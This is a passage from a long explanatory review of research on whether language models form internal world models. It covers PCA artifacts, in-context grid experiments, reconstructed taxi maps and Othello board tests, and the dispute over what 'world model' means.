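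The deletion experiment used word vectors, not a language model trained on altered text. A matching shape in Gemma is limited evidence of where the shape comes from, because anything that makes similarity depend on distance in the calendar produces the same waves.

### Horseshoes, migrations and random steps

Statisticians knew these shapes long before language models existed. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured the distance between two members by the share of 669 votes in 2005 on which they differed, then transformed it so that large distances levelled off. When they plotted the members using multidimensional scaling, the method behind the newspaper maps of US cities, each party formed a horseshoe.

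Diaconis and colleagues showed that politicians spaced evenly along a single left–right line would produce such a curve. If x runs from 0 at one end of the line to 1 at the other, the two leading axes are approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), much like the line and arch for the five years. The bend is therefore not evidence of a second political dimension. The order along the curve is informative, and it mostly agreed with an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal each politician was.

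A similar problem arose in genetics, where neighbouring populations tend to have similar gene frequencies. Maps of the principal components of such data have peaks that look like the starting points of migrations. John Novembre and Matthew Stephens argued in 2008 that PCA produces sine and cosine waves whenever genetic similarity declines with distance. *Sines of expansion* (2008), a blog post about their paper, adds that the migrations may still have happened, but that these maps are a poor way to detect them. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) proposed a version of PCA that models the local similarity separately.

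Even a path of random steps can look orderly. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated 1,000 independent steps in 10,000 dimensions. Each principal component was close to a smooth cosine wave, so plotting two of them against each other gave a regular curve. They proved that, for very long walks in very many dimensions, the kth component holds a share of the variance equal to

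6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore explains about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, even though the walk has no preferred direction. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in such plots may not be meaningful. The paper interprets one turning point in its own data only because a separate measure shows the same trend.

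In all these cases PCA reflects a real order of politicians, places or steps. PCA itself adds the bends and turning points, so they don't need a separate explanation. An arch of historical years shows that a model represents nearby years more similarly than distant ones, but not that it has a second dimension of time.

### Which pictures depend on these methods

The boards and the best-known maps come from supervised probes rather than PCA, so the probe or its labels could supply the structure. PCA uses neither coordinates nor labels, but it can turn a simple decline in similarity into an elaborate shape.

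| Picture | Method | What could produce a similar picture |
|---|---|---|
| Othello and chess boards | Supervised classifiers | A probe that computes the board itself, or squares that are easy to guess |
| World maps and timelines | Supervised regression | Country labels, spelling or word associations |
| Map of the night sky | PCA, then supervised regression | Either kind of artifact |
| Newspaper map of US cities | Multidimensional scaling, then rotation and scaling to fit the real map | Any similarity that declines with distance |
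| Circles of months and arches of years | PCA | Any similarity that declines with distance |
| Grids from random walks on a graph | PCA | Activations that mix neighbouring words |

The bent grid drawn from Othello probe weights also combines probing and PCA. Input-only baselines are suitable controls for probes, but a better control for a PCA plot is simulated data with the same decline in similarity and no other structure.

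### Grids from a walk through words

The last row of the table refers to experiments in which a model learns a layout from its prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "milk" and "sand", on a 4×4 grid. They generated a long list of words by moving at random from one square to a neighbouring one, and gave only this list to Llama-3.1-8B. To continue the list correctly, the model has to name a neighbour of the last word.

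To plot the words, the researchers averaged each word's recent activations in a late layer and applied PCA to the 16 averages. As the list grew longer, the points moved into a recognisable grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the points formed a ring. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the first two components still showed the normal order of the week. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, so a plot of only the first two would have missed it.

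To avoid relying on plots alone, Park and colleagues also measured how far apart neighbouring words were in the activations:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

The sum, called the Dirichlet energy, covers all neighbouring pairs, and h_i is the average activation for word i. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. They suggested that the model searches for a low-energy arrangement and that this arrangement lets it predict valid moves.

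Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Some attention heads copy information from the previous word into the current one. Others, known as induction heads, look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model can predict "bird" after the next "apple". Every step in the list goes to a neighbour, so this copying produces valid moves without any map.

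The copying can also produce the picture. Suppose "apple" is in a corner next to "bird" and "house". Averaged over many visits, its activation becomes roughly

apple + ½ bird + ½ house

Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers, then mixed in its neighbours' vectors once. PCA showed a shapeless cloud before the mixing and a clear grid afterwards. Random vectors with this many numbers are almost at right angles to one another, so two mixed vectors are similar only if they contain some of the same original vectors. This happens only when the words are one or two steps apart. Similarity therefore declines with distance, which is why the grid appears in the PCA plot.

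Experiments on the real model support much of this account. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads cut its accuracy from about 90% to about 40%, and removing the 32 strongest previous-word heads instead cut it to about 30%. Removing 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The grid remained without the induction heads but disappeared without the previous-word heads. However, real attention heads transform what they copy, and a single round of mixing doesn't explain why the grid appears so late in the list.

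Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, had already analysed repeated mixing across many layers. In their simplified transformer, averaging over neighbours weakens patterns that change sharply from one square to the next and preserves those that change slowly. The words' original meanings fade because they vary irregularly across the grid, and PCA then plots the slow patterns that remain. The averaging also lowers the energy, so a fall in energy doesn't show that the model is minimising it. The proof takes the attention patterns as given, but Yang and colleagues found that the assumed types cover over 70% of the attention connections in a real model.

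The grid may still play some part in the model's predictions. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome deleted three dimensions that contained most of the grid picture, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Deleting three random dimensions had no such effect. Also removing the 32 strongest previous-word heads lowered accuracy to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%. The model evidently uses information in those three dimensions, but they also help identify individual words, so the drop doesn't prove that the model uses the words' arrangement in a grid.

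A more direct test is a task that models cannot do by copying. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models the list of words, then examples of a rule such as "move two squares down", and asked them to apply the rule to a new word. The activations reflected the layout as the models processed the list, but accuracy was only about 40% even on the 4×4 grid, where the models did best. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates explicitly, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty in learning the rule was only part of the problem. Closed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes succeeded, but not reliably.

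The open-weight models also performed poorly at continuing the walk when a few formatting tokens separated the list from their answer, although the layout was just as clear in their activations. This would be expected if the models mostly copy what followed earlier occurrences of the current word, because after the formatting tokens, the current token is no longer a word from the grid.

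## Maps and boards reconstructed from what models output

Researchers can also collect a large amount of a model's output, work out which map or board would make it correct, and draw that. This method needs no trained probe, but the picture can contain only information that reaches the output. A layout can be clear in a model's activations even when the model answers questions about it badly, as happened with the grids of words.

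### A street map from taxi directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns in eight compass directions, such as N or SW, but no coordinates or names for the intersections along the way.

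They made three sets of routes. One had 2.9 million shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Another had 31 million shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks. All three models almost always predicted a legal next turn, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes for new pairs of places were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

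Linear probes, the usual test of activations, also identified the current intersection from the models' last layer. Their accuracy was 91% for the model trained on shortest paths, 92% for noisy shortest paths and 99% for random walks, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

To reconstruct each model's map, Vafa and colleagues had it generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. They began with the intersections in their true positions and no streets, then followed each route one turn at a time:

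1. If the reconstructed map already has a street in the required direction, the algorithm follows it.
2. If it doesn't, but the real Manhattan has one, the algorithm adds that street.
3. If neither has one, the algorithm invents a street. It considers every intersection within a set distance and picks the one from which the route can continue for the most steps.

The algorithm also limits how many streets can leave an intersection, and abandons a route that would need more. It adds false streets only when a route makes an illegal turn, which favors the model. Even so, the map for the random-walk model is tangled, with some streets labelled northwest that run east and others that would have to be flyovers across several blocks.

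Part of the tangle comes from the way the map is drawn. If a false street labelled "south" leads to an intersection farther north, the drawing shows a line that heads south and then loops back. The label does contradict the destination, but the loop makes the contradiction far more noticeable.

Vafa and colleagues tried limits of four and eight exits per intersection, and of half a mile and a mile for the length of a false street. False streets appeared under every setting. For the random-walk model, the algorithm abandoned 1,987 routes under the strictest limits and 1,323 under the loosest. About 20% of the routes, or 1,280, were invalid, so the algorithm must have abandoned hundreds of valid routes under the strictest limits. False streets had presumably used up the permitted exits at some intersections. If so, the map also depends on the order in which the algorithm reads the routes.

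As a control, the researchers took valid routes and changed turns at random, at the same error rate as the model. The map reconstructed from these routes was much cleaner than the one from the model's routes, which rules out isolated wrong turns as the explanation. The control does not rule out a model that has a correct map but sometimes tracks the taxi's position incorrectly. One wrong turn in an otherwise correct route is easy to repair with a short false street to the real next intersection. If a model instead continued as though the taxi were several blocks away, the best repair would be a long street across those blocks.

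### Driving with detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models could still produce valid routes after detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
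| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

With detours on just one turn in a hundred, the model that was best at finding shortest paths failed on almost a third of its routes. Its training data contained only shortest paths, so the failures may be due as much to unfamiliar input as to errors in its map of the streets. The random-walk model performed well until detours made up more than half of the turns. When each detour was the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, its score fell to 0.51 with detours on 75% of turns.

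### Why legal moves are weak evidence

A model can make legal moves without tracking anything. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which nobody wins and players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

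Looking further ahead can distinguish positions that allow the same next moves. Suppose column 1 has room for three more discs in one position and two in another, and the other columns match. Both positions allow the same next moves, but only the first allows three consecutive moves in column 1. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states in the simplest description of such a system, some continuation is allowed from one but not the other.

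For two states q₁ and q₂, let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. Here "shortest" means that both states still allow everything up to the last step. The model's version, B_M, comes from two sequences, s₁ and s₂, that lead to those states. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, set at 1%. Two scores compare the sets:

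recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|

precision = |B_M ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B_M|

L(q) is the set of continuations that are legal from state q, M(s) is the set that the model accepts after sequence s, and the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The distinction test applies both scores to pairs of different states. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to one intersection with the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both sequences, so B_M should be empty. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one sequence and check whether the model accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts them all and 0 otherwise.

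| Model | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk taxi model separates different states almost perfectly but fails the compression test half the time. Its compression score was 1.00 when the researchers compared only the next turn, so the failures appear only over longer continuations.

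The Othello rows use the two models that Li and colleagues trained. The random-play model passes every test, consistent with the accurate boards that probes read from it, while the championship model fails them. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the championship model's choices, only 5% of its games remained legal, while the random-play model never fell below 96%. Training on next moves can therefore produce behaviour consistent with a complete board, but doesn't always.

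The compression test is very strict. If 30 continuations contain 1,500 turns in total and the model accepts each turn with a probability of 99.95%, it will accept all of them only about 47% of the time. In a smaller test, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised the random-walk model's compression score from 0.46 to 0.79, while precision stayed at 1.00 and recall was 0.97. Lowering it to 0.0001% raised compression to 0.99 but reduced recall to 0.11.

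The tests also penalise models that imitate purposeful behaviour. A strong Othello player avoids many legal moves, so a good imitator should give those moves a low probability even if it tracks the board perfectly. It may also make different predictions after two move orders that reach the same position, because the orders could be typical of different players. This could explain some of the championship model's low scores, but not its illegal moves after detours.

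### A correct map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk taxi model's activations to find the source of its errors. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations from many visits to it and subtracting the overall average. By comparing new activations with these directions at layer 18, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

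They then changed the taxi's location in the model's internal state. In each test, the taxi was one turn from its destination. They subtracted the direction representing its real intersection and added the one for another intersection that was also one turn away but required a different turn. The model then chose the right turn for the new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they added the direction for a random intersection.

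The evidence for streets is good but less complete. The researchers added an intersection's direction, gave the model a turn, and checked which of 4,516 intersections' directions grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. They also decoded a map in the conventional way, by fitting a ridge regression from the intersection directions to latitude and longitude. The regression reached an R² of 0.99 on held-out intersections, though even an untrained network scored about 0.5.

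Beckmann and colleagues attribute the tangled map mainly to the routes that Vafa and colleagues requested. The origin and destination were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Because the model imitates random walks, its routes wandered and were sometimes still at least 20 turns from the destination after 60 turns. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test, but produced 57% of the departures from the street map.

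When the activation along the correct intersection's direction weakens, the activation for a wrong intersection can exceed it, because the directions for thousands of intersections overlap. The model may then output a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the real one. The reconstruction algorithm has to add a false street to account for that turn, even though the streets represented inside the model have not changed.

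The researchers tested this explanation by adding the correct intersection's direction after every turn. The share of routes with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. That score is still well below 1, so either the edit only partly restores the position or other faults contribute.

They also found that a model can fail the compression test even when it treats two routes to the same place alike. In all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed, both routes produced activations that matched the correct intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test therefore also measures how hard the rest of the journey is.

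This defence applies only to the random-walk model. In the shortest-path model, the same method identified the current intersection about 19% of the time, although Vafa and colleagues' trained linear probe had reached 91%. The two readouts work differently, but on this evidence the shortest-path model has a much poorer map.

Longer training also helps. Vafa and colleagues trained the random-walk model for only one pass over its data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same routes for six passes. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes when detours replaced 75% of its turns, compared with 0.50 and 74% in the original study. A version that also learned to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next turn scored 0.71 on compression and completed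 95% of routes. The false streets on its reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Beckmann and colleagues ran the original benchmark code on models trained with these two objectives and got compression scores of only 0.52 and 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that, for the harder case of shortest paths, training a model to predict several turns at once improved compression and robustness to rare detours.

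### Testing what a model learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model that has learned the Othello board should rely on it when learning a new task from a few examples. They call their test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some ways of generalising over others.

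For each test, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and compared the resulting models' predictions on other move lists. No prediction is right or wrong here, because the labels are arbitrary. But two move lists that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. If m(x) is the prediction for move list x, the two scores are

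R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | different states)

R-IB measures whether the model gives similar outputs for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between inputs in different states. Both are rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model that gives every input the same label gets a perfect R-IB and a very poor D-IB.

The researchers ran the same test on a much simpler world they called a lattice, in which a walker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. The table compares transformers with the LSTM and Mamba-2, two kinds of network that carry a running summary from one token to the next.

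| Model | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the pretrained models made legal moves at least 99% of the time. But on Othello, the pretrained transformer scored no higher than an untrained copy on respecting the board (R-IB), and lower on distinguishing between boards. The untrained copy's R-IB may be high because two move lists that reach the same board always contain the same squares, and even random weights preserve some information about which squares appeared.

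### Wrong boards with the right moves

If the pretrained models don't generalise by board, they might generalise by legal moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves. After Black's opening C5, for example, White can reply C4, C6 or E6, and would have the same three replies if the disc on C5 were missing:

```
   After C5           C5 missing
   3 4 5 6            3 4 5 6
C  . . B .         C  . . . .
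D  . B B .         D  . B B .
E  . W B .         E  . W B .
F  . . . .         F  . . . .
```

The difference can affect which moves are legal. If White replies at C6, Black can outflank that disc by playing C7 on the real board, but not on the other board.

To see whether models make errors of this type, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained on a million games to output the whole board. In one example they printed, the predicted board has several wrong discs but the same legal moves as the true board. When Mamba models predicted the wrong discs during fine-tuning, the board often still had the right legal moves. Some agreement would occur by chance, since a disc that doesn't lie on a playable line can change colour without affecting the legal moves.

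The researchers also split D-IB into two parts. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.62 on pairs with different legal moves, so it gave the same prediction more often when the boards allowed the same moves. All five kinds of network showed this gap on both Othello and the lattice, where the three middle positions allow the same moves. But 0.46 is well above 0, so the models did not treat boards with the same legal moves as interchangeable.

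Beckmann and colleagues found similar groupings inside the taxi model. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to any other group's average. But the model also represented intersections within a group separately, so a model can group states by legal moves and still have a detailed map. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the grouping makes the model more robust, because when it confuses two similar intersections, its next turn is probably still legal.

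### Does fine-tuning test the board a model already has?

The inductive bias probe labels boards at random, so even a model with perfect information about all 64 squares would have to memorise which boards are 0 and which are 1. Its activations also contain the move history, and with only 100 examples the fine-tuned model could learn the labels from that instead of from the board. A low score could therefore mean that the model doesn't represent the board, or just that the board is one of several features from which it could learn the labels.

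Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered the pretrained transformer's R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. The number of fine-tuning steps mattered much less. The Othello inputs covered only 210 move orders leading to a single ten-move position, and the shorter sequences within them. They included no positions from the middle of a game, where tracking flips is hardest.

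Pretraining evidently produced something useful for more natural questions about the board, even though the transformer's scores on random labels were no better than an untrained copy's. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict which colour had more discs, pretraining raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. It raised accuracy from 86% to 97% for predicting whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half. Across the models, the correlation between a combination of the two inductive bias scores and accuracy on these tasks ranged from about 0.48 to 0.96.

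Vafa and colleagues designed their inductive bias test to measure how a model adapts to new tasks, and it does so more directly than a probe on fixed activations. Board edits don't measure this, because they change the position but leave the weights unchanged. Othello-GPT can use its internal board to choose moves without building on that board when it learns a new task. The test's results are evidence against the broader idea that a model's world model automatically transfers to new tasks.

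### Asking whether each point is land or water

Researchers can draw maps of the Earth from large language models' answers. In 2024, for *Charting New Territories*, Roberts asked GPT-4V for about 50 coordinates along a country's outline and plotted them. Such a request lets the model reproduce a familiar outline as a whole.

In *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* (August 2025), a blogger who writes as "henry" divided the world into a grid, usually in steps of two degrees, and asked about each point separately. The prompt gave the latitude and longitude and told the model to reply only "Land" or "Water". A two-degree grid requires about 16,200 questions, and each cell is roughly 220 kilometres wide at the equator.

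If p(Land) and p(Water) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two words, the brightness of a cell is

p(Land) / (p(Land) + p(Water))

Some companies don't reveal these probabilities. The blogger usually asked their models about each point four times and counted the answers, which allows only five shades. Cost limited the Claude Opus test to one answer per point, so every point on its map is entirely land or entirely water. Differences in how sharp the coastlines look may therefore come from how the blogger sampled the answers.

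The maps from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models improved with model size. The map from the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, was all land. At 7 billion parameters, smooth blobs appeared roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be. Larger models produced recognisable continents. The best maps, including those from GPT-4.1 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had fairly crisp coastlines.

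The blogger argues that the smooth blobs are evidence against rote memorisation, which should produce specks of land around well-known cities. The argument is reasonable, but a model could also produce blobs by learning that certain ranges of numbers usually go with land. One map has a cross where latitude and longitude have the same number. No geographical feature lies there, so the answers must depend partly on the digits in the question. Commenters also noted that Wikipedia and public databases contain huge numbers of coordinates.

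Later training also affects the maps. A Qwen model specialised for programming drew a much worse map than the general-purpose version, and the chat version of one OpenAI model drew a very different map from its counterpart. These models may have lost geographical knowledge or become worse at expressing it in this format. The blogger chose not to score the maps against a real one, so these comparisons rely on visual judgement.

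In the comments, Jorgensen objects that the method underestimates what models know. A person might draw a good world map from memory and still be unable to say whether 14° S, 52° W is on land. Another commenter had asked GPT-4 in 2023 to draw countries by writing code, and thought the results showed more geographical knowledge than the map made from coordinates. *GPSBench* (2026) examines how well language models understand coordinates, including distances, relative positions and which place lies at a given point.

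### What answers and activations can each reveal

The map of land and water is built from the model's answers about whether each coordinate is on land. This avoids the main weakness of a decoded map, where a regression trained on the right locations could produce continents even if the model's internal states held only country labels. The map also covers oceans and deserts, where a map made from place names has no dots.

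The two kinds of map test different abilities. A probe recovers a place's position from its name, whereas researchers draw the map of land and water by giving the model coordinates and asking what is there. A model could place Lagos accurately from its name and still fail to recognise the city's coordinates. A poor map of land and water is therefore weak evidence against a good internal map, and a good map of land and water doesn't show that the model uses a single map for both tasks.

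As with decoded boards, people set the layout of these maps. The blogger's program plots each answer at the coordinates given in the question, and Vafa and colleagues placed every intersection at its true location before drawing any streets.

Reconstruction from output also tests whether a model's answers are consistent over many steps, which a probe's accuracy at one position doesn't measure. The shortest-path taxi model passed the linear probe but failed after a few detours. However, the output doesn't show where an error arose. Beckmann and colleagues examined the same random-walk model as Vafa and colleagues, and its illegal turns could come from a map with false streets or from a good map on which the model sometimes mistracks the taxi's position. To separate these explanations, Beckmann and colleagues had to read the taxi's position from the activations and correct it during the ride.

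## What each side concluded about world models

Vafa and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the random-walk taxi model than Beckmann and colleagues did, though the two groups disagreed about few of the measurements. The wider argument over decoded boards and maps has followed the same pattern since early 2023. Some participants doubt a finding, while others accept it but dispute whether what was found should be called a "world model".

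### From the windowsill to a "literal map"

In an essay for The Gradient, Kenneth Li reached a conclusion in two steps. Li first wrote that an accurate probe left open whether the model relied on the board information the probe had found. Li concluded that the model had developed a world model and was using it to choose moves only after describing the edits to its internal states. Later work with linear probes and simpler edits supports both steps for the model trained on random games.

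The conclusion is weaker as a claim about language models. The question in the essay's title is about large language models, and Li presents the crow as a stand-in for one, but the experiments used a small network trained only on Othello moves. Li acknowledges much of this at the end. The researchers knew the rules and the 64 squares in advance, and the board position contains everything about the earlier moves that matters for the next one. Li writes that for a real language model, researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model they would be looking for.

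Melanie Mitchell recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that Chris Olah and the deep-learning pioneer Andrew Ng were impressed. She was not, because the nonlinear probes might have computed the board state themselves. The linear probes changed her mind, and she and her collaborators tried unsuccessfully to disprove the finding.

Nanda, who found those linear probes, drew a narrower conclusion. In a section of the post headed "This is not about world models", Nanda took the Othello result as strong evidence that a next-token predictor can form a model of a world without ever seeing that world, and thought it nearly settled whether this is possible. Nanda considered it a separate question whether ordinary language models do this, and thought researchers should answer it by studying language models.

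On 4 October 2023, Wes Gurnee announced on X "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2". The blog entry *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) preserves the post. In the first version of their abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark went further and concluded that language models learn "literal world models". In a later version, as quoted in *World Properties without World Models*, they claim only "the basic ingredients of a world model".

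"Literal" was accurate in that the probe's output can be printed as a map, but the word also suggested that the model uses a map, which the probe doesn't show. Some readers took the printed map itself as proof. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein call the map "striking visual evidence" and infer from its clear organisation that the representations go beyond statistical associations. The map can't support that inference, because static vectors for Wikipedia articles produce a blurrier version of it.

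### Cities in the Atlantic

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus soon replied on Substack. He had "little doubt in the results" but rejected Gurnee and Tegmark's interpretation of them. He wrote that nobody who knows geography would put dozens of cities in the Atlantic, thousands of miles off the East Coast of the United States.

The cities that the probe places in the ocean are evidence against a precise map. But a least-squares probe pulls uncertain predictions towards the average location, which lies east of North America. An imprecise representation of a city's location could therefore be enough to put its dot in the ocean, and the misplaced dot doesn't show what the model would write if asked whether Newark is on land.

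The computer scientist Ernie Davis proposed a better test, which Marcus quotes. Davis would ask the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the sea and one that it places correctly. If the probe put Boston 2,000 kilometres too far east, for example, the decoded position would be about 3,600 kilometres from London, while the real distance is about 5,300. If the model answers 5,300, it isn't using the decoded position. Davis bet "very long odds" that the model wouldn't use the decoded position.

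That is probably a safe bet, since most of the models that Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested gave far more accurate star coordinates in their answers than probes could recover. But winning it would not show that the model has no map. The model might represent Boston's position accurately in a form that the linear probe misreads, and the error on the printed map would then come from the probe. A more informative test would check, across many pairs of cities, whether the errors in the model's answers correlate with the errors in the decoded distances.

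Marcus also said that the finding was old, citing the newspaper maps of 2009 and the word-vector study of 2017, and doubted that language models did any better than the older methods. He was right about the history but wrong about the models' performance. *World Properties without World Models* compared the two approaches on most of Gurnee and Tegmark's places and found that the smallest Llama-2 model's median error was less than a third of that of the best static vectors. The same comparison supports Marcus's broader point that much of the map can be recovered without a language model.

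Critics object that a correlation between a model's internal states and a board or map does not show that the model uses it. Researchers have largely answered this objection for Othello boards by editing the internal states. For geography, Chen and colleagues looked for the missing causal evidence and concluded that an internal model of space "governs" what language models do, but moving cities towards their true locations in the internal states barely improved the model's answers.

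### Four senses of "world model"

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term "world model" has no precise definition. The participants use it in at least four senses, and different results are relevant to each.

| Sense | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| A state that a simple probe can read | High accuracy on unseen cases, well above what the input or word statistics allow | Accuracy no better than those baselines |
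| A state that the model uses | Edits that change the output as the new state requires | An accurate probe, but edits without the matching effect |
| A state with correct transitions | Long or unusual sequences that stay valid, and the same continuations after different routes to one state | Legal next steps followed by contradictions later on or after a detour |
| A state that guides new tasks | After a few examples of a new task, answers that depend on the state | Answers that depend on something else, such as which moves are legal |

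Failures in the first two rows are harder to interpret than successes. A probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, as happened with black and white discs, and an edit can fail because it reached too few layers.

Kenneth Li and two co-authors of the Othello study have since tried to make the first two senses exact. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from a world W and an observation function α that turns it into the network's input. The early layers f₁ convert this input into activations. The network contains a world model M if there are simple functions g and φ such that

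φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

For Othello, W is the game, α converts the game into a list of moves, and g is the linear probe. The function φ labels each square of the real board as mine, theirs or empty. The equation requires the board read from the activations to match this real board. The network uses M if its output can also be calculated from M, just as legal moves can be calculated from a board.

They also require M to be learned, meaning that no function as simple as g could produce it directly from the input. The colours of the discs meet this requirement, but the occupied squares do not, because the move list already gives them.

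The Othello researchers Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this condition to question geographic maps in particular, which puts them close to Marcus on this point. Word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography, so a network that receives those statistics may not have learned its map. But Llama-2 receives a place's name as input, not co-occurrence statistics, and a linear probe recovers location much better from its later activations than from the vectors for the name's tokens. By that measure, Llama-2's layers add a substantial part of the map.

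Their definition deliberately ignores performance. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. They also leave out the effects of actions. Vafa and colleagues instead start with states and transitions, which they test through behaviour. The taxi model trained on shortest paths has a position that can be read from its internal states, but it breaks down after a few detours. The two definitions therefore support different conclusions about the model, even though the two sides don't disagree about the data. News coverage easily loses this distinction. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that a model gave nearly perfect directions without forming an accurate internal map, although the researchers had reconstructed that map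 from the model's routes.

For the fourth sense, MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) uses an example from astronomy. Kepler's laws predicted the planets' positions, but Newton's also applied to cannonballs, tides and satellites. On this account, a network could be like Kepler's laws, making excellent predictions in one domain without learning anything that applies to another.

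In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell sorts world models by the questions they can answer, using a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas. The scale runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system) to a full simulator. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a simulator can also predict what would happen if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell puts the place-name results at the map level and knows of little evidence that language models contain detailed simulators.

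### Disagreements about facts and about words

Marcus and Gurnee disagree partly about what "model" means. Both accept that the probe is accurate, but Marcus reserves the word for something that a system can use for other purposes, such as navigation. The factual part of the disagreement is whether Llama-2 uses the information that the probe decodes. Gurnee and Tegmark say that an accurate probe does not imply use, but the first version of their paper also describes the neurons they found as "strong evidence that the model is truly using these features". Davis bet against the model using them. The neurons did affect some predictions, but no experiment has shown Llama-2 calculating with decoded coordinates.

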